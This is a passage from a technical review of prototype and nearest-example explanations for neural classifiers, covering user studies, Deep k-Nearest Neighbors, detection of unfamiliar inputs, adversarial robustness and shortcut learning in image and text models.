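A painted square is also easier to notice than most real confounders. Bontempelli and colleagues ran a second test on twenty bird species with natural backgrounds. Changing the backgrounds lowered the performance of a network that relied on them, and some of its prototypes highlighted patches of background. A user might not question such a patch, since people expect to see water behind a seabird.

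### Neighbours and racial bias

Papernot and McDaniel used neighbours to examine a known error in a network trained on ImageNet. Stock and Cissé had found that a popular ResNet labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium as "basketball". They discussed this as possible bias, in which the network associated dark skin with basketball.

Papernot and McDaniel ran the photograph through the same kind of network and retrieved the ten training images from the class "basketball" whose activations in the last hidden layer were closest to the photograph's. Seven showed Black players and three showed white players. In many of the ten, the ball was in the air near the top of the picture and similar in colour to the football. This suggested that the ball had contributed to the answer.

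They then cropped the photograph to remove the ball. The network's answer changed to "racket", and the ten closest images in that class were all of white tennis players. These players wore white, as Obama did, and many had a hand in the air in front of a green lawn. Papernot and McDaniel conclude that the ball contributed to the first answer in addition to skin colour. They say this does not necessarily contradict the bias the earlier study found.

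The crop is better evidence than the neighbours because removing part of the photograph changed the answer. This answer therefore depended on what was removed, most obviously the ball. Skin colour may also have had an effect, since Obama's was the same in both versions. A more direct test would change only the apparent skin colour in many photographs.

The count of seven out of ten is weak evidence either way. If half of ImageNet's basketball images showed Black players, ten images picked at random would include seven or more about 17% of the time. Interpreting the count requires knowing the share in the whole class, which Papernot and McDaniel do not report. They also took neighbours only from the predicted class, so they could not tell how close the photograph was to images of American football. The case is a good example of using neighbours to find a possible cause, but it does not measure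 how biased the network is. Papernot and McDaniel left reducing bias by removing or adding training images to future work.

### Nearest examples against heat maps

A reading procedure is useful only if it helps people make better judgements. Most of the following experiments showed people the nearest training examples beside one of the original network's decisions. None showed k-means centroids or the clusters behind them.

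The largest comparison with heat maps comes from *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). In it, 320 people without special expertise saw photographs with a ResNet34's label and confidence score, and judged whether each label was right. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw either a heat map of important pixels or the three closest training images from the predicted class. The table gives the average percentage of correct judgements on ImageNet photographs and on photographs of 120 dog breeds.

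| Additional information | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Heat map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people shown the nearest images did significantly better than people shown GradCAM heat maps. They could often see that the nearest images did not match the photograph. In one case, the network had mistaken a bee-eater for a lorikeet, and the lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. People did about as well with GradCAM as with a heat map from software that had no information about the classifier, so they seem to have learned little about the network's decisions from GradCAM.

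With dog breeds, people were less accurate when they saw the nearest images than when they saw the confidence score alone. Few people can tell a Bernese mountain dog from a Gordon setter, though most know what a teapot looks like. When the network confused two similar breeds, the nearest images looked like the dog in the photograph, which made the wrong label more convincing.

These averages come from an artificial mixture of images. The network was wrong on two thirds of them, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Half of the errors came from adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs. On this estimate, people shown nearest images reached 82.88% for dog breeds. A rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence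 score reached 81.14%, and the other groups scored below that. So whether nearest images helped with dog breeds depended on how many of the photographs were adversarial.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw nearest images were right 76.67% of the time, compared with 68.00% for the five who saw GradCAM maps. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but the result matches the one for people without expertise.

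The study also gives a reason to test region maps with people. Researchers often grade heat maps by their overlap with a box around the object. These grades correlated only weakly, between −0.12 and 0.22, with whether people judged the label correctly. A region map for a nearest-prototype lookup could mark a bird accurately without helping anyone decide whether the species is right.

### Examples can make errors look reasonable

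Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, ran three experiments with handwritten digits. People judged a network's answers with or without training examples that resembled the input, and the network's error rate varied from 3% to 60%. The only effect of the examples was that people rated wrong answers as more correct, though they still recognised those answers as wrong. Ratings of correct answers did not change.

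*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect in two experiments with 349 people. It also found that people trusted the network less and rated it as less reasonable once more than 4% of its answers were wrong. Showing examples may therefore make single errors look better without preserving trust in the system as errors accumulate.

People may have given more lenient ratings because they understood the errors better, since a badly written 6 can look like a 0. Alternatively, the examples may have persuaded them without improving their understanding, which would harm someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier.

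The 2022 HIVE study, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, found a similar problem with networks that have built-in prototypes. It tested several kinds of visual explanation, including ProtoPNet's, with nearly 1,000 people. Participants tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong, and could not reliably use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. ProtoPNet is closer to a prototype lookup than the methods in the nearest-example studies are, but it does not get its prototypes by clustering.

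In *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) report a more favourable result, but their evidence is weak. They asked people to identify wild bees with the help of a network's suggestions. One group of 34 also saw which visual concepts, such as "fuzzy orange", the network's activations matched. The prototypes for these concepts were pictures from an image generator. A control group of 41 saw only the suggestions. Out of ten bees, the first group identified 8.24 on average and the control group 8.05. When the network was wrong, the first group followed its suggestion 23.5% of the time and the control group 29.3%.

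Chiaburu and colleagues write that the explanations help people spot wrong predictions. But each person saw only two wrong predictions, and scores within each group varied widely. The difference of 0.19 bees has a standard error of about 0.34, so chance could easily have produced it. The same is true of the difference in how often people followed wrong suggestions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar material

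The contrast between everyday objects and dog breeds suggests that examples are less useful to people who do not know the subject. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested this more directly with 96 English speakers. Each person judged a network's answers for ordinary digits and for digits in Kannada, a southern Indian script that was new to them. Every answer came with the three nearest training examples, and 43% of the answers were wrong.

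People confirmed nearly all the correct answers for ordinary digits and 90% for Kannada. They spotted 77% of the errors for ordinary digits, but 43% for Kannada. These percentages seem to exclude neutral ratings. On a five-point scale from wrong to correct, the average rating for errors was 2.15 for ordinary digits and 3.15 for Kannada, which is slightly on the "correct" side of neutral.

People who know ordinary digits know how much a 2 can vary and still be a 2. Three similar examples of a Kannada digit do not teach someone how much that digit can vary, particularly when all three come from the wrong class. People still rated the examples for misclassified Kannada digits as fairly helpful, at 3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for ordinary digits. User ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation works. The study had no group without examples, so it cannot show whether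 the examples helped or harmed people's judgements.

### Typical examples instead of the nearest ones

The nearest training examples can be a bad choice for exposing an error. If the network mistakes an odd-looking 3 for a 7, the closest sevens in the training data are probably odd too and will resemble the 3. Typical sevens would make the difference easier to see.

Ford and Keane (2025) tested this idea in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*. Their method first finds the image regions that matter most for each class. It then makes a typical image of the class by taking the median value of each pixel over the training images, and chooses the three images from the predicted class that differ least from this typical image in the important regions. The chosen images were closer to the typical image than ordinary nearest neighbours were (an average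 distance of 4.14 instead of 5.55), but farther from the input (6.87 instead of 4.92).

The experiment had 98 participants, who judged 36 answers for Kannada digits, half of them wrong. One group saw typical examples and the other saw ordinary nearest neighbours:

| Measure | Typical examples | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people judged correctly | 70% | 65% |
| Answers that people misjudged | 17% | 21% |
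| Average rating of wrong answers (1 = wrong, 5 = correct) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Average rating of correct answers | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Seconds per answer | 12.9 | 15.7 |

Typical examples made people faster and somewhat better at spotting errors, without making them doubt correct answers. The test covered only clean, centred digits in one script. Trust, satisfaction and ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly between the groups. Ford and Keane suggest that this may be an advantage, because people judged the answers more accurately without trusting a system they did not fully understand any more than before.

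This result is the most relevant one for a k-means lookup, because the images closest to a centroid are also typical of their cluster. But Ford and Keane used one typical image per class, computed from pixels, while a lookup may have five centroids per class, computed from activations. A centroid for an unusual kind of 7 could have the same problem as an odd nearest neighbour. A display for users who do not know the subject could therefore include images from the predicted class's most central cluster as well as from the nearest prototype's cluster. Comparing the two kinds of display on the same decisions would show whether the extra images help.

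## Detecting predictions that the training data do not support

A nearest-prototype lookup gives every input a class, even an input that resembles nothing it has stored. Suppose the encoder maps a photograph of a lorry to the activations (0, 12). The nearest prototype is the cat prototype (1, 4), at a distance of 8.06, so the cat and dog lookup returns "cat". The photograph at (3, 2) was only 1.41 from its nearest prototype.

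An input can lie far from the class boundary just because it is far from all the training data, so distance to the boundary cannot be used to detect the problem. The lorry's activations would have to move by 3 before the answer became "dog", while those of the photograph at (3, 2) would have to move by only 0.71.

### Setting a distance threshold

The simplest remedy is to reject any input that lies too far from its nearest prototype. *VERITAS* (2025) describes a system that monitors neural networks in mobile-phone base stations and sets this limit from the training data. For each class, the system computes the mean of the activations and sets a radius around it that covers 95% of the class's training examples. Using a separate radius for each class makes sense because some classes are more spread out than others.

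A radius set from training examples can be too small, because their activations usually lie closer to the centroids than those of new inputs. In the cat and dog example, every training photograph lies 1 from its centroid, so a radius of 1 would reject the photograph at (3, 2). Using held-out examples avoids this bias. With 200 held-out cat photographs, the radius would be the 190th smallest distance, and about 5% of future cat photographs would fall outside it. Setting a separate radius for each prototype requires more held-out data, since even 100 examples per prototype leave only five beyond the radius.

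The stored points can also be the training examples themselves. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses one such method, which Sun and colleagues published in 2022. It scales all activation vectors to length 1, measures how far each of n reference examples is from its k-th nearest neighbour, and sorts the distances. To reject a share α of familiar inputs, it sets the threshold at the n(1 − α)-th distance, which is the 950th for 1,000 examples and α = 0.05. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the nearest prevents one stray training example from making an input count as familiar.

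Both thresholds control only how many familiar inputs the lookup rejects. The number of unfamiliar inputs it catches depends on where the encoder puts them. If the encoder puts a lorry right beside the cats, no threshold on these distances will catch it.

A ratio of distances is another option. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes the Trust Score, which divides the distance to the nearest neighbour outside the predicted class by the distance to the nearest neighbour inside it. With prototypes in place of neighbours, the score is 2.00 for the photograph at (3, 2) and 1.17 for the lorry. The distances from an input to two stored points can't differ by more than the distance between those points, so the ratio approaches 1 as the input moves away from both. The ratio is also 1 on the boundary between two classes, so a low score can mean either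 that the input is unfamiliar or that it is of a familiar kind but hard to classify.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors checks whether an input's neighbours have the same label at every layer of the network. Papernot and McDaniel, who proposed the method, reason that when a network misclassifies an input, some layer must have moved it from its own class towards the wrong one. If the neighbours have one label in the early layers and another in the late ones, the prediction is suspect.

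The method works like this:

1. Run every training input through the network, and store its activations at each layer with its label.
2. For a new input x, find the k training examples with the most similar activations at each layer, measured by cosine.
3. For each class j, count the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j. Call this count α(x, j).
4. Compute the same count for a set of held-out examples, using each example's true label as j.
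5. For each class, compute the share of held-out counts that are at least as large as the new input's:

   p_j(x) = (number of held-out counts ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of held-out examples)

6. Predict the class with the largest p_j(x). That largest value is the prediction's credibility.

The method also reports a "confidence", which is 1 minus the second-largest p_j(x).

Suppose a network has three layers and k is 5. For a new photograph, 3 of the 5 neighbours at the first layer are cats, 4 at the second and 5 at the third, and the rest are dogs. The count against "cat" is therefore the 3 dogs, and the count against "dog" is the 12 cats. Suppose also that ten held-out examples have the counts 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Four of these are at least 3, so p is 0.4 for "cat". None is as large as 12, so p is 0 for "dog". The method predicts "cat" with a credibility of 0.4 and a confidence of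 1.

The confidence is high because the training data give "dog" almost no support. The credibility of 0.4 means that 40% of held-out examples had at least as many disagreeing neighbours as this photograph, not that "cat" has a 40% chance of being right.

A classifier can also reject predictions whose credibility falls below a threshold. If a new input comes from the same source as the held-out examples, its count against its true class is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of their counts. Rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 therefore rejects at most about 10% of such inputs. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst suggest withholding low-credibility predictions or using them to decide which new examples people should label.

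Credibility depends on the neighbours' labels, not their distance. If all 15 of the lorry's neighbours were cats, the count against "cat" would be 0 and the credibility would be 1, however far away they were. The method relies on unfamiliar inputs having neighbours from several classes, which is less likely when there are few classes. With two classes and 15 neighbours, the count against the winning class can't exceed 7, so credibility in the example can't fall below 0.1. A distance threshold is therefore a useful addition.

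### What clustering would save and lose

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors stores the activations of every training example at every layer instead of clustering them. Early layers can have tens of thousands of activations per image. At 20,000 activations per image, storing the 60,000 MNIST training images takes 1.2 billion numbers for one layer, while 50 centroids would take one million. Searching the full set is also slow, so Papernot and McDaniel use an approximate search that compares an input only with likely candidates.

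Clustering would save most of that memory and time but make the label counts much coarser. Papernot and McDaniel use 75 neighbours per layer, more than the 50 centroids in total. With only the nearest centroid at each of three layers, the count against a class could only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and credibility could take at most four values. Centroids also hide places where classes overlap. If a few dogs lie among many cats, a new input there has some dogs among its neighbours, but its nearest centroid is probably a cat centroid. In early layers, where members of a class are still spread out, an average may describe few of them well.

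Clustering loses less when the detector uses a distance threshold. If every training vector lies within r of its centroid, an input's distance to the nearest centroid and its distance to the nearest training vector differ by at most r. Both distances lead to the same decision for an input many times r away from the training data. Inputs that resemble the training data without belonging to any class are harder, because r may be as large as the difference the threshold must detect.

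### How it did on images

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. It classified 99.1%, 90.9% and 93.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.2%, 90.6% and 93.4% for the networks alone.

They then gave the digit networks images unlike their training data. The table compares the average credibility with the average probability the network assigned to its predicted class.

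| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Network's own probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | letters A to J in computer fonts | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | digits rotated by 45 degrees | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | objects and animals from CIFAR-10 | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | house numbers rotated by 45 degrees | 33% | 18% |

According to the paper's introduction, these results show a credibility below 10%, while the network's own probability was 20% to 50%. This is accurate for MNIST but not for SVHN.

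A low average score on unfamiliar images doesn't show that the score separates them from familiar ones, because it may be low on familiar images too. The network's own probability was above 80% for most ordinary test images, while credibility was much more spread out. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the method for MNIST in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* and measured an average credibility of 66% on ordinary digits. The drop from 66% to 6% or 9% is still large, but the overlap between the two groups matters more than their averages, and later studies usually measure the overlap.

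### How it did on text

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, applied the method to six text tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Replacing the network's head with the neighbour vote changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on every task. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 81.0%. They labelled each stored text with the class the network predicted for it, so the neighbours show how the network classifies similar texts, even where its prediction differs from the human label.

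Wallace and colleagues used the neighbours mainly to estimate which words mattered to a prediction. They removed one word at a time and measured how far the share of neighbours with the predicted class fell, whereas the usual approach measures the fall in the network's own probability. In film reviews averaging 20 words, the neighbour score highlighted 3.65 words per review and the network's probability highlighted 5.79. Many of the extra words, such as "about" and "movie", had little to do with sentiment.

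They also tested whether the score took account of context. In 66 positive reviews, they replaced "great" with phrases such as "terribly impressive", then ranked the words from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68 by the network's probability, usually at or near the most negative, and 7.9 by the neighbour score.

On SNLI, the neighbour score exposed shortcuts that the network had learned. Earlier research had found that some words in the second sentence reveal the answer, because the people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping". Both the neighbour score and the network's probability ranked "nobody" as the most important word in every contradiction where it appeared, but the neighbour score ranked "sleeping" higher, with an average rank of 1.64 compared with 2.34 for the probability.

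Wallace and colleagues mostly relied on their own judgement of the highlighted words and did not test them with readers. They also found that the score can miss words when a review makes the same point in several ways, because removing one of those words hardly changes the neighbours. The neighbours' labels were useful, but for film reviews and SNLI they found no neighbouring training examples that a person could make sense of as explanations.

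### Small changes made to mislead

Papernot and McDaniel hoped that Deep k-Nearest Neighbors would also resist adversarial images. Under three standard attacks on their three datasets, the networks' accuracy fell to between 0.7% and 27.1%, while the method classified between 13.6% and 94.4% of the altered images correctly. In the early layers, many neighbours of an altered image still came from its original class.

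Those attacks targeted the network, not the neighbour search. Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the search, and this attack succeeded on 19.6% of the MNIST images and 70.0% of the SVHN images. They argued that it often changed an image so much that a person might read it as a different digit.

A stronger attack by Sitawarin and Wagner reduced the method's accuracy on MNIST from 98.83% to zero. The average change to an image was equivalent to shifting every pixel by about 8% of its range. Some of the altered digits looked ambiguous, but others were still easy to read.

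Credibility averaged 0.05 on these images, low enough to detect many of them. But when Sitawarin and Wagner allowed somewhat larger changes, equivalent to about 12% of each pixel's range, accuracy was 0.59% and average credibility rose to 0.38. A threshold of 0.38 could reject more than a third of ordinary digits and would still accept many of the altered ones. They conclude that credibility can't detect their attacks without a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary images. In the slides for their talk, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) nevertheless describe the method as apparently more robust than other algorithms, because misleading it takes a larger change.

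Papernot and Frosst replied that an attack on this method succeeds only if the wrong answer also has high credibility, since a user would otherwise reject it. They added that they do not claim the network itself has become robust. The reply is convincing for the altered images with an average credibility of 0.05 but less so for those averaging 0.38, which overlap with ordinary digits.

One response was to change the encoder. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes a neighbour search on the frozen activations of a network trained to resist small changes to its input. Such networks tend to be less accurate on ordinary images, and the neighbour search was meant to recover some of that accuracy.

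### Guarantees from distances to prototypes

A model that resists known attacks may still fail against a better one, so some researchers look for guarantees instead. The nearest prototype stays the same if the activations move by less than half the difference between their distances to the nearest and second-nearest prototypes. If the encoder stretches any change to the image by at most a factor of L, dividing this safe radius by L gives a safe radius for the image.

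In an ordinary encoder, L may be so large that the guarantee is worthless. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, therefore train the encoder to keep L small. During training, they add random noise to each image x to make a second image y, and penalise the encoder by

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²).

The penalty is zero as long as the activations move at most L times as far as the image. L is set to 0.032, then the encoder is frozen and one prototype is trained per class. A smaller L does not necessarily give a larger safe radius, because it also brings the activations of different classes closer together, which shrinks the gaps between distances.

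On MNIST, the resulting classifier was much harder to mislead. Under a standard attack that could change each pixel by up to 20% of its range, it still classified 52.9% of the digits correctly, while the accuracy of every classifier on an ordinary encoder fell to nearly zero. The table shows how much the penalty reduced accuracy on unaltered images, and how often the trained encoder still exceeded the limit when Khan and colleagues tested it with random noise. Imagenette is a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

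| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with an ordinary encoder | 97.82% | 79.18% | 76.40% |
| Accuracy with the penalty | 98.09% | 76.49% | 67.19% |
| Image pairs that exceeded the limit | 25% | 95% | 55% |

Because the encoder often exceeds the limit, dividing by 0.032 doesn't give a guarantee. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the robustness as empirical. A penalty ten times as heavy reduced the share of CIFAR-10 pairs over the limit to 40%, but accuracy fell to 67%. On Imagenette, the share fell to 13% and accuracy to 31%.

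The gains outside MNIST were also smaller. One of the attacks searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The penalty raised the average size of that change from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST, but left it at 0.194 on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues have not yet tried AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that has shown many earlier defences to be less robust than claimed. They also warn that their own early tests made the classifier look much more robust than it was, because the attack was set to increase the training penalty as well as the classification error, which made the attack weaker.

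Prototypes seem to help even without the penalty. Under the simplest of the three attacks, the prototype classifier on an ordinary encoder did better than a standard head on the same encoder on all three datasets. But its prototypes were trained to keep the classes apart, so k-means centroids may not do as well.

Some prototype classifiers have strict guarantees. According to Khan and colleagues, a version by Voráček and Hein classifies 80.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and for 40.5% of the images it provably gives the right answer under any change up to a set size. An ordinary network trained to resist attacks got 71.6% right without an attack and 9.8% under one. The size of a change in this comparison is measured by LPIPS, a score that compares the activations of a separate network, rather than in pixels. LPIPS is meant to reflect how different two images look to people, and the guarantee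 is meaningful only to the extent that it does.

Such a guarantee does not help detect unfamiliar inputs. Half the gap is 0.69 for the lorry at (0, 12) and 0.71 for the photograph at (3, 2), so both would have nearly the same safe radius. The lookup would classify the lorry as a cat, and small changes would not alter that classification.

### Distance as a detector in recent studies

*Prototype Fusion* resembles a clustered version of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. It stores the mean activations of each class at the last three blocks of the network, scaled to length 1. For a new image, it takes the highest cosine similarity to any class mean at each block and averages the three values. If the average is below a threshold, the method labels the image unfamiliar. The method needs no training, and class means computed from 5% to 10% of the data work well. Three blocks consistently gave better results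 than the last block alone.

The table shows the method's results with a ResNet-18. Each figure is the percentage of unfamiliar images the detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. NNGuide is a detector that uses similarity to individual training examples.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Network's own probability | NNGuide | Class means at three blocks |
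|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 19.2 | 16.1 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 83.0 | 68.3 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 46.3 | 41.6 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 79.8 |

Class means detect house numbers well, which look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. They do slightly worse than the network's own probability at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs but different classes. A lookup for dog breeds would probably have the same difficulty with a breed missing from its training data, and this may be the case that matters most in use.

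The paper reports the best average result on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, but this holds only for the share of unfamiliar images accepted, which was 43.0% compared with 45.6% for LaREx, the closest rival. LaREx ranked the familiar image above the unfamiliar one in 89.0% of pairs, compared with 87.0% for the paper's method.

Other studies disagree about which distance to use. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from a class mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction, so it allows for clusters that are longer than they are wide. *COMBOOD* (2026) found that the distance to the nearest training examples, measured at the last hidden layer, detected unfamiliar inputs more accurately and faster than the Mahalanobis distance, whether those inputs were close to the training data or far from it. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reported that a version of the Mahalanobis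 distance combining several scales did best.

Differences between encoders may explain part of this disagreement. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers. They grouped unfamiliar images as near, intermediate or far from the training data. On convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between classes did best for near images, while scores based on the geometry of the activations, including NNGuide, became more competitive for far ones. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading detectors mostly measured how much of an activation vector the main directions of the training data fail to capture.

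They also found that prototype-based scores do better when neural collapse has gone further, which makes sense because tighter classes allow a smaller threshold radius. But *Don't Collapse Your Features* reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls activations towards their class centres, makes detection worse. This is possibly because an encoder trained to ignore differences within a class may also ignore the differences that would reveal an unfamiliar input. Tight classes are therefore not enough to show that a distance threshold will work.

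Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier built a predictor that uses eight measurements of collapse to shortlist the detectors likely to suit a network, without needing any unfamiliar images. They fitted it on one convolutional design and tested it on another. The best detector on the shortlist had an average shortfall from the best available detector that was 55% to 80% smaller than that of any single detector used everywhere. A user would still have to choose from the shortlist.

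The same study found that simple scores based on the network's own probabilities were best at catching ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs. Someone who still has the original head can therefore use its probability to flag doubtful answers and the distance to the nearest prototype to flag unfamiliar inputs.

It helps to test a distance threshold on slightly unfamiliar inputs before relying on it. One way is to remove a class from the lookup and count how many of its images the threshold rejects. If the encoder was trained on that class, this test is too easy, because the encoder has already learned to separate that class from the others. A fairer test uses classes the encoder has never seen, such as a new breed.

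## What a near prototype leaves unexplained

The nearest prototype explains the last step of a lookup's decision, but not why the encoder put the photograph near that prototype. Most objections to explaining decisions by prototypes start from this omission.

### Near in what respect?

Two photographs can have similar activations because both show a tabby or because both show the same kind of sofa. The distance between them is a single number, so we can't tell from it which is the case. In the cat and dog example, the photograph at (3, 2) is 1.41 from the prototype (2, 1), but so are inputs at (1, 2), (1, 0) and (3, 0), and each differs from the prototype in a different direction. Listing the differences one activation at a time would not help much, because hidden units don't come with labels for what they represent.

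An estate agent's client knows what makes houses alike and can object to a bad comparison, but a person whose photograph lies 26.1 from a stored picture doesn't know what makes the two similar, so they have no basis for objecting. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point: a user who can't understand why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other. The degree of similarity is also hard to interpret, because a distance of 26.1 is meaningful only when compared with other distances from the same encoder.

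Angelov and colleagues, who build such classifiers, list as a limitation that prototype methods often rely on similarity measures people can't interpret. They treat this as a separate open problem, to be solved by encoders designed to be interpretable at every step. That may be the right way to divide the work, but it weakens the case for prototypes, because an ordinary classification head on top of such an encoder might be understandable too.

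Card, Zhang and Smith (2019) give a stronger reply in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*. Their classifier replaces the head with the distance-weighted vote of Cho's soft k-NN, taken over all the training examples. An example's weight is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.0001 at a distance of 3, so a few close examples often decide the vote. Card and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to explain why the network weights the training examples as it does. But they argue that everything after the weighting step is far more transparent than an ordinary head, and that a user can look at the heavily weighted examples and judge whether the classifier is behaving reasonably. They also suggest having the encoder output only a few numbers, so that people can plot the training data and see where a new input falls.

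How well this reply works depends on what the user needs. A developer looking for mislabelled training images only needs to see the neighbours. Someone contesting a decision usually needs to know which feature of their case the classifier responded to, and neither the neighbours nor the plot shows this.

### When almost any example would do

After Angelov and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, randomly chosen prototypes worked as well as k-means centroids. If almost any picture of a lorry can serve as the lorry prototype, an input's closeness to that prototype shows little more than that the encoder grouped the input with lorries.

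The best reply is that the nearest example may still show what kind of lorry the input resembles. In a relevant test, reported in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) randomly merged the original classes in image, text and table datasets into two, so that cats and aeroplanes might share a label. After training classifiers on the merged labels, they checked how often the most similar training example came from the same original class as the input. With straight-line distance in the last hidden layer, this happened 63% of the time on average. Chance would give about 20% where each merged class contained five original ones, but about 50% where it contained only two, as in some of the datasets.

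So the nearest example carried information about the kind of input, but straight-line distance between the raw inputs did just as well on average, at 64%. This is understandable, since nothing in the training rewarded the network for keeping the kinds apart. More complete neural collapse would leave even less of this information in the last hidden layer.

Deleting the winning prototype and running the lookup again is an easy way to check whether a decision depended on that prototype. If the photograph at (3, 2) loses the prototype (2, 1), its closest remaining prototypes are a cat and a dog, both 2.83 away, so that decision did depend on (2, 1). If repeating this test on held-out inputs almost never changes the class, the individual prototypes are interchangeable, and the display should present them as samples of a class and not as the reason for a decision.

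### Similarity that people cannot see

A classifier can match two birds on something other than what makes them look alike to people, though people who see the pair side by side will assume otherwise. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using photographs of 200 bird species. They saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. They then trained ProtoPNet on the mixture and tested it twice, first with the same 100 species compressed and then with all the photographs in their original form. The last column of the table shows the results of a remedy in which each training image had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species.

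| Encoder | Same species compressed as in training | Original photographs | Original photographs, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19% | 44.75% | 76.32% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14% | 46.12% | 77.70% |
| VGG-19 | 81.08% | 49.60% | 76.30% |

The drop must come entirely from the 100 compressed species, because the photographs of the other species were the same in both tests. If the ResNet-18 network classified both groups about equally well in the first test, its accuracy on the formerly compressed species fell from about 80% to about 9%. The network had evidently learned to rely on the compression.

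None of this was visible in the explanations. For a compressed photograph, ProtoPNet would highlight a bird's wing and show a similar wing from the training data, which looked sensible. When Hoffmann and colleagues fed in the nearly identical-looking original, the similarity score dropped sharply. In the cases they plotted, the ranking of the prototypes also changed.

An ordinary head would probably have learned the same shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show that prototypes make classifiers less reliable. It does show that a sensible-looking match is weak evidence that the classifier relies on sensible features. In the bird experiment of Angelov and colleagues, a careful viewer could at least have found the painted squares. ProtoPNet and a k-means lookup both measure distances between activations, so a lookup built on the same encoder would have the same weakness.

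The remedy worked well, with little loss of accuracy. A ProtoPNet that Hoffmann and colleagues trained only on original photographs reached between 75.75% and 79.58%, within two points of the last column for each encoder. The similarity scores also became steadier, though not completely steady. But someone has to suspect compression before they can vary it. In a hospital, the equivalent could be a scanner used mostly for the sickest patients. The researchers expect the problem to be worse in medical imaging, where people are less able to spot a flawed comparison than they are with birds.

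Deliberately crafted, invisible changes to a picture can also make ProtoPNet match a prototype to an unrelated part of it. Training the network to resist such changes made these mismatches much less common but lowered accuracy by about 20 points. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, found more generally that someone can alter prototypes, on purpose or by accident, without making the explanations look less convincing.

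### Near examples and causes

A display of similar training examples invites the reading that the network gave this answer because it had learned from these pictures. Nearness doesn't establish that. The direct test would be to remove a picture from the training data, train the network again and see what changes. Koh and Liang proposed a measure based on this idea in 2017, which Hanawa and colleagues define as

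influence = (loss on the new input without the example) − (loss on the new input with it),

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the class in question. A large positive value means that the network would do much worse on this input if it had never seen the example. Retraining once per example is impractical, so researchers estimate the influence from gradients, which describe how each example's loss changes when the network's weights change slightly.

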